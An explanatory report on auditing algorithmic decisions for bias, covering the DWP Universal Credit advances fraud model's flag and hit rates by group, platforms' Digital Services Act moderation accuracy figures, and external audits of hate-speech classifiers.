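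The model uses age. The National Audit Office says this is because age can affect the value of an advance. But Universal Credit's main age rules reduce payments to people under 25 and to some under 35, and don't distinguish a 40-year-old from a 60-year-old. The National Audit Office's reason would therefore justify giving the model a few age bands, but not letting it treat a 60-year-old as riskier than a 40-year-old.

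People aged 66 and over can claim only through a partner or after moving from the older tax credit system. The model had few requests from this group to learn from, and may have treated ordinary features of those requests as suspicious.

Fraud may also be more common among requests from people aged 55 to 65. Multiplying the two ratios shows that flags led to 1.6 times as many refusals per 1,000 requests in this group as among people aged 35 to 44. But if riskier requests were the whole explanation, the older group's hit rate should have been higher than the younger group's, and it was lower.

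Weaker information about older people can also mislead the robust test, but it is a less likely explanation. When a model flags so few requests, weaker information would usually mean fewer flags for older people, not more. It could still explain the result if many older people's requests shared an ambiguous feature that put them all just above the cut-off.

The way the department counts hits probably doesn't explain the gap either. The department treats every refusal as a correct flag, so if caseworkers refuse people who can't produce documents in time, some of the hits are honest claimants. If older people have more trouble producing documents, their true hit rate would be even lower than the published one.

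### Why figures that move together don't prove fairness

The Department for Work and Pensions treats consistency between the two measures as indicating a "good" outcome. If a group has more flags and more hits, or fewer of both, the department concludes that the model is flagging the group in line with the amount of fraud among its requests. Like the robust test, this rule picks out the three groups over 45. For people under 35, couples and people who reported an illness, the robust test is inconclusive, but the department's rule counts the result in the model's favour.

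The results for couples show why that is a mistake. The model flagged couples slightly less often than single claimants, but its flags of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. The department judged this a good outcome because both ratios were below 1. The hypothetical figures below produce the same two ratios.

| | Single claimants | Couples |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
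| Requests the model flags | 200 at 20% risk | 166 at 4.8% risk |
| Requests the model passes | 9,800 at 6% risk | 9,834 at 1% risk |
| Relative flag rate | 1 | 0.83 |
| Relative hit rate | 1 | 0.24 |

Here the model applies a clear double standard, flagging couples' requests at 4.8% risk but passing single claimants' requests at 6%. Couples still get fewer flags overall because so few of their requests carry any real risk.

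The control sample suggests the real model may have done something similar. Since the model flags at most about 4% of requests, a representative sample must consist almost entirely of requests it passed. Flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in the control sample, so passed requests were about a third as likely to be fraudulent as flagged ones. But flagged requests from couples were only a quarter as likely to be fraudulent as flagged requests from single people.

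If couples accounted for less than a third of all flags, their flagged requests were less risky than the average request the model let through. In that case, the department would have found more fraud by reviewing passed requests at random than by reviewing couples' flagged requests. Most of the passed requests presumably came from single claimants.

This argument depends on the control sample being representative of all requests, and the department has not published how many sampled requests caseworkers refused. But the argument gives a stronger reason for concern than the robust test alone, and the department's rule obscures that reason. The argument doesn't work for people who reported an illness, whose hit rate was 0.55 times that of other claimants.

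### The conflicting accounts of nationality

The assessment describes the result for non-UK nationals in two ways. The results section calls their hit rate "equivalent" to that of UK nationals, which fits a ratio of 0.97 that is not statistically significant. But the conclusions cite a "reduced likelihood of those referrals being correct" for this group as a reason to retrain the model. The National Audit Office also lists non-UK nationals among the groups with a disparity.

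An equal hit rate would not clear the model. Under a single standard, non-UK nationals should be flagged 2.27 times as often only if their requests are riskier, and their hit rate should then be higher too. When the robust test's condition holds, an exactly equal hit rate points to a lower threshold for non-UK nationals, though perhaps only slightly lower. But their true hit rate could easily be a little higher than that of UK nationals, which would make the result inconclusive again.

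If recent arrivals struggle to document their circumstances and caseworkers refuse them for that reason, the published ratio overstates how often the flags were right. Whatever the threshold was, honest non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to face a review.

### The department's defence and its critics

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It gave several reasons:

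- A person makes every decision, without knowing the score.
- A refusal doesn't prevent the claimant from asking again or decide the underlying benefit claim.
- Flagged requests that caseworkers approved had a median delay of one day, the same as for other fraud checks.
- Checking everyone's evidence in advance would burden far more honest people.

The department also argued that a disparity doesn't mean a group commits more fraud, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Someone who invents a 60-year-old claimant adds to the fraud recorded for that age group. This could explain why the model flags older people more often, but not why those flags are less accurate.

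A low hit rate is defensible in itself. By the cost formula, a threshold of 13% treats a missed fraud as about seven times as bad as wrongly delaying an honest request. The model saved £4.4 million over three years, or a little over £600 for each refused request, so that weighting may be reasonable if an honest claimant usually loses one day. But the formula justifies a lower threshold for a 60-year-old only if missing fraud does more harm in that age group or a delay does less.

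Human review protects honest people from a wrongful refusal, but they still have to go through the review. The National Audit Office points out that groups the model flags too often also have to do more of the work of finding evidence. A median of one day doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it leaves out people who gave up.

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, argues that the model is "riddled with algorithmic bias". It cites disparities in age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness, and wants the department to pause any model whose disparities it can't explain. The published figures are good evidence of a lower standard for older claimants and some evidence of one for couples, but they are inconclusive for nationality and illness. A pause would be easier to justify if retraining failed to close the age gap.

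Critics also accuse the department of secrecy. It analysed the model's fairness in early 2024 but refused to publish the results, arguing that publication would make fraud easier. In its annual report, it said only that there were no "immediate concerns of discrimination". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request and accused the department of introducing such tools before it understood the harm they could do.

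### What has happened since the assessment

In July 2025 the department promised to retrain the model and then measure whether the age and nationality gaps had narrowed. The December 2025 register entry repeats a general policy of retraining when a fairness assessment finds disparities, but does not confirm that the department had retrained this model. The department does not appear to have published new figures by group since.

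On 10 July 2026 the department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The committee published the correspondence in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Evidence that a model is effective does not establish that it is fair, because a model can be three times as accurate as random selection while most of its mistakes fall on one group.

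The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK under the Brexit agreements, closed its own inquiry on 6 August 2026 without further action. The IMA concluded in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model" and that European citizens with rights under the agreements faced no increased risk of disadvantage. The evidence is confidential, so outsiders can't check it.

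Leaving nationality out of a model doesn't ensure that it treats nationalities equally. Other features, such as a short UK work history, can be more common among foreign nationals and raise their scores. If such a feature predicts fraud less well for them than for UK nationals, a model without nationality data can't correct the error. The IMA's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the 2.27 ratio, unless the gap has closed since March 2025 or mainly affected people from outside Europe.

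In October 2026 an MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share the department had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The minister's answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This statement is narrow, because the advances model sends payment requests to a caseworker, which the department may not count as referring a claim for fraud investigation.

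The model is therefore probably still in use. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported in April 2026 that it was, and the IMA described the model's safeguards in the present tense in August. The October answer doesn't contradict this, and the department does not appear to have announced withdrawing the model.

The department's use of such tools may soon grow. In summer 2025 a ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, described the advances model as the only machine-learning model in live service at scale. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing another to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, though staff will still make the decisions. Big Brother Watch expects the department to review more than two million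 claimants by the end of the decade, so a lower threshold for one group in the new model could affect far more people than the advances model does.

### What the department's own records could settle

The department could measure the implied thresholds directly, because it has both the scores and the caseworkers' decisions. It would take requests that scored close to the cut-off and compare refusal rates across age groups. If caseworkers refused 13% of these requests from people aged 35 to 44 and 7% from people aged 55 to 65, the model would be flagging older claimants on weaker evidence. Detecting a gap of that size would take at least about 390 reviewed requests per group.

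The department probably has enough flagged requests to do this. With 2,300 refusals a year and a hit rate of at most 22%, the model must flag more than 10,000 requests a year. The department probably has fewer reviewed requests just below the cut-off, since most of the randomly chosen low-risk requests will have much lower scores, but it could review more of them for a few months. For people aged 66 and over, it would need several years of data, and might do better to send their requests through another check.

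Unlike the data on flagged requests, the control sample includes outcomes for people whom the model passed. Splitting it by age, nationality and couple status would show each group's base rate, how much fraud the model misses, and whether the model is worse at judging some groups. That would help to show whether the robust test's condition holds. It would also show whether passed requests from single people really are riskier than flagged requests from couples.

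The sample may currently be too small for this. Schofield told the committee that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure exactly how many advance requests are fraudulent. It could create one by extending the control group. The department already reviews some randomly selected existing Universal Credit claims, and those reviews could serve the same purpose for the new model.

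An auditor should also separate refusals for proven fraud from refusals for missing evidence, and count only proven fraud as a hit when comparing hit rates. The department could publish the results without helping fraudsters much, because refusal rates near the cut-off, split by age, don't reveal the cut-off or the features that raise a score.

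## What can be tested from platforms' published moderation figures

The Department for Work and Pensions published relative flag rates and hit rates for the same groups. Social media platforms publish far more numbers, but rarely both rates for the same groups. The best source for an outsider is the moderation reports that platforms must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also report how accurate their automated systems are in each official EU language.

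### What the law requires

The DSA requires platforms to report only "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* called the information platforms had supplied under this rule essentially meaningless.

Since July 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, with separate rows for each type of moderation system. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right, precision is what this report calls the hit rate, and recall is the share of violations that the system catches. The regulation lists "hit rate" as another name for recall.

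Under the regulation, platforms should also describe, "where possible", how these figures vary between groups such as demographic categories. This breakdown comes closest to the hit-rate test, but it is optional. INACH, a network of organisations that oppose online hate, reviewed platforms' reports from 2024 and 2025 and found none that broke down hate-speech enforcement by protected characteristic.

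The first reports in the new format cover July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports from eight large platforms. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what LinkedIn did. Maynard runs a public dashboard that collects the figures by service and language.

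### What each platform counts as an error

Meta used to report an "automation overturn rate", which is a reversal rate rather than a hit rate. PPC Land gives it as 7.47% for both Facebook and Instagram in 2024. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a hit rate called "enforcement precision", the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide.

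Meta gave a precision of 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram in its DSA reports for the second half of 2025. These figures cover automated moderation in the EU, so they don't contradict the global ones. But a change of definition can evidently move a hit rate by several points, as much as many of the gaps between groups that an auditor would look for.

TikTok's precision was 97.6%, the share of automated decisions that the company, quoted in Social Media Today, said had been "confirmed as correct". This figure is a hit rate if reviewers checked a random sample, but it is closer to a reversal rate if "confirmed" means that nobody successfully appealed.

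TikTok reports a recall of 93.8%, the same as the share of violating content that its automated systems acted on without human review. The company seems to have divided automated removals by all removals. This would leave out violations that nobody found, which a recall figure should include. Drecksler (2026) reports that automated systems made 94.1% of about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026.

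X said in an older report that its error rate was "represented by" the number of appeals and successful appeals in each country. Its newer report gives a precision of 99.8%. The two reports measure different things, so the newer figure doesn't show that X became more accurate.

A reversal rate can make a platform look much less accurate than its hit rate does. Stieffatre, a journalist at Agence Europe, cites European Commission figures showing that platforms overturned 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested over two years. A platform with that reversal rate could still be right in 96% of its removals, because most people don't appeal.

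### Working out which cases a platform tested

The three DSA figures can reveal something that platforms don't state directly: how common violations were in the cases they used to measure accuracy. Let b be the base rate in that sample, A the accuracy, p the precision and r the recall. The system misses b(1 − r) of the cases. It flags br/p of them, of which br are hits, so br/p − br are false alarms. Adding the two kinds of error gives

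1 − A = b(1 − 2r + r/p)

The only unknown is b. Once it is found, the flag rate in the sample is br/p. The table gives the results for the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, on the assumption that each platform measured all three on the same cases.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Base rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% at most |
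| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

The results for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube could describe ordinary posts, but TikTok's can't because nearly every case in its sample was a violation. This fits the suspicion that its recall covers only content it removed. A system that flagged everything in that sample would have had a precision of 96%, almost as high as TikTok's 97.6%. TikTok's precision may still be a genuine hit rate, but its accuracy and recall are poor measures of how the system handles ordinary videos.

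Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same cases, because a system with 94% precision and 95% recall must have an accuracy of at least about 89%, whatever the base rate. Snapchat may have averaged several systems or used different samples for different measures.

### Comparing groups with these figures

Facebook and Instagram are a useful trial for the method because they share moderation guidelines, infrastructure and reviewers. Facebook's hit rate is one percentage point lower than Instagram's, which under the hit-rate test would suggest that Meta removes Facebook posts on slightly weaker evidence. But removing posts on weaker evidence should also catch more violations, and Facebook's recall, the share of violations caught, is 21 points lower. It is more likely that violations are harder to distinguish from permitted posts on Facebook, or that the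 mix of violations is different. The one-point gap may also be mostly rounding.

The same check works for languages. If one language has lower precision and higher recall than another, its threshold may be lower. If both are lower, a weaker classifier is the more obvious suspect. In a hypothetical example, a platform reports these figures for two languages:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
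| Published accuracy | 99.49% | 99.00% |
| Published precision | 96% | 90% |
| Published recall | 60% | 75% |
| Calculated base rate | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Calculated flag rate | 0.75% | 2.5% |

Language B has a higher flag rate and a lower hit rate, so the robust outcome test indicates a lower threshold for its posts. But if the platform rounded both accuracies to 99%, language A's flag rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2% and language B's from 1.25% to 3.75%, so an outsider couldn't tell which language the system flagged more often. Facebook and Instagram round their overall accuracy to 100%, so publishing one or two more decimal places would make their figures much more useful.

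### What remains unverified

The calculated flag rate is only as good as the sample. Sampling is usually the only way to get a flag rate, since platforms don't publish how many posts people write in each language. *Trading nuance for scale* points out that the DSA doesn't even require them to report the language of the content they moderate.

Counts of flags are unreliable too. Platforms must also submit a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, and the totals should match those in their reports. For actions that TikTok took on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, Trujillo and colleagues found 169 million in the database and 259 million in the company's report. Snapchat's totals were 0.7 million in the database and 20 million in its report. Facebook's were much closer, at 184 million and 172 million.

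Separability is unknown, and the overall hit rate mixes easy and difficult kinds of moderation. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), spam made up 56% of automated removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, and hateful conduct made up 2.3%. Even if every removal for hateful conduct had been wrong, the overall hit rate for these removals would have been only 2.3 percentage points lower than if they had all been right.

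The mix can also create false differences between languages. Suppose a system is right about 99% of the spam it removes and 80% of everything else, with the same thresholds in every language. A language where spam accounts for 60% of removals has a hit rate of 91%, and one where it accounts for 20% has a hit rate of 84%. Comparing one classifier at a time would avoid this.

Reviewers' standards are another unknown. INACH's review lists 154 Meta reviewers for Dutch and six for Estonian. Estonian has roughly a twentieth as many speakers, so Meta isn't obviously neglecting it. But if those six people also judge whether the system's removals were correct, one unusually strict reviewer could noticeably raise the Estonian hit rate, while one among 154 would hardly affect the Dutch rate. The reviewer counts don't show whether Meta applies a lower threshold to either language.

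AI may soon make some of these judgements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is using AI to help measure how common violating content is, and that its next reports will reflect this. If Meta also used AI to check whether removals were correct, any mistakes the checking model shared with the moderation system would inflate the hit rate.

The language of a post is a poor proxy for the group its author belongs to. Under the regulation, a German video with English subtitles counts as German if the violation is in the audio and as English if it is in the text. If the violation is only in the images, the video counts towards neither. If a Muslim woman in Lyon writes in French, her posts are counted with all other French posts. If she writes in Arabic, they aren't included in the figures by language, because Arabic, like Hebrew and Turkish, isn't an official EU language.

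### The review of Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew

The best-known comparison of Arabic and Hebrew moderation therefore comes from a review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (BSR, 2022) examined how Meta moderated posts during the outbreak of violence in May 2021. BSR used Meta's internal data, individual cases and interviews with people affected, but its public report doesn't give the underlying rates.

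BSR found more over-enforcement (wrongful removals per user) in Arabic and more under-enforcement in Hebrew. Meta's systems also proactively detected potentially violating Arabic content at a much higher rate than Hebrew content. These differences arose partly because Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew, and partly because it sometimes sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. BSR concluded that Meta's policies and practices had biased effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but found no evidence that this was intentional.

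These findings are serious, but they don't establish that Meta removed Arabic posts on weaker evidence. Suppose Meta removes 150 posts per 1,000 Arabic-speaking users, 30 of them wrongly, and 20 posts per 1,000 Hebrew-speaking users, four of them wrongly. Arabic speakers suffer more than seven times as many wrongful removals per user, yet the hit rate is 80% in both languages. A higher rate of violations in Arabic could produce this pattern with equal thresholds, and so could Meta's failure to look for violations in Hebrew. Meta had no Hebrew classifier, so there was no automated Hebrew hit rate to compare with the Arabic one.

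BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out ten fully and four partly and to study whether six others were feasible, and it rejected one. It added that its response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings. Meta also introduced a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, but it reportedly was not using the classifier on Instagram comments in October 2023, when it lowered its cut-offs there.

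### Audits that send test posts to a classifier

Outsiders can test classifiers themselves instead of relying on platforms' figures. They take texts that people have already labelled as hateful or harmless, send them to a moderation service and compare the results with the labels. Hartmann and colleagues did this with services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and with Perspective, using more than five million queries based on four datasets.

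The study found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including posts that used reclaimed slurs or challenged hatred. They also missed hatred expressed without slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

*Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier audit, published error rates for four of the services. Results on two of its datasets show how much these rates depend on the test material.

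| Service | Harmless texts flagged, Jigsaw | Toxic texts missed, Jigsaw | Harmless texts flagged, HateXplain | Toxic texts missed, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 46.3% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 63.6% | 10.3% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 78.2% | 4% |

Amazon's good result on the Jigsaw data may be misleading, because its developers had probably trained the service on those texts.

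All four services tended to flag too much speech about people of colour and LGBTQ+ people, and most were unreliable at detecting hatred of Asian, Latino and disabled people. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed only the group named in a sentence. Sentences naming most minority groups received higher toxicity scores than those naming the majority group, but the differences were fairly small. This experiment gives clearer evidence of unequal treatment than a gap in error rates, because the rest of the sentence stays the same.

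Because the auditor in these audits chose every text, including those the service passed, the denominators are known and the auditor can calculate flag rates, error rates and AUCs for each group. A large gap in AUC, like the one in Amazon's service, is a warning that separability may also differ on live data.

The audits can't be used to work out the hit rate on live traffic, however, because the auditor also chose the base rate. Half the texts in each of the 2024 audit's datasets were toxic. With that mix and Amazon's error rates on the Jigsaw data, 92% of its flags would be correct. If only 1% of posts were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, 11% would be correct. The error rates would probably change too, since live traffic contains many posts, such as birthday greetings, that are easier to judge than test material.

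Newer tests have the same limitation. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested models that can read a platform's rules before judging a post. One of its datasets pairs every comment that breaks a rule with one that doesn't, which fixes the base rate at 50%. In another, made from real Bluesky posts, 30% are unsafe.

An auditor also doesn't know which threshold a platform uses or what other signals it combines with a service's score. A platform might remove posts only at very high scores, or send lower-scoring ones to human reviewers. Its hit rate could then be far higher than it would be under the service's default settings.

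### People who write posts and people whom posts discuss

Audits usually group texts by the people they discuss, whereas the hit-rate test groups flagged posts by the people who wrote them. A classifier that misses hatred of Muslims leaves Muslim readers exposed to it, but the people who wrote the missed posts may mostly be non-Muslims. If the classifier flags harmless posts about Muslims, it affects everyone who writes about them, including journalists and friends.

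Members of a group may write about it more than others do, so a classifier that makes more errors on posts about the group can also make more errors on members' posts. The difference between members and other people can be much smaller than the difference between topics, though. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of harmless posts that mention a group and 5% of other harmless posts. If members mention the group in 10% of their harmless posts and other people do so in 1%, the classifier flags 6.5% of members' harmless posts and 5.2% of everyone else's, so the rate for members is only about a quarter higher.

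The two kinds of group overlap most for reclaimed slurs, because the people who use them harmlessly are mainly members of the group the slurs target. Even then, an auditor would need to know who wrote the posts to calculate that group's hit rate, and most public datasets leave that out.
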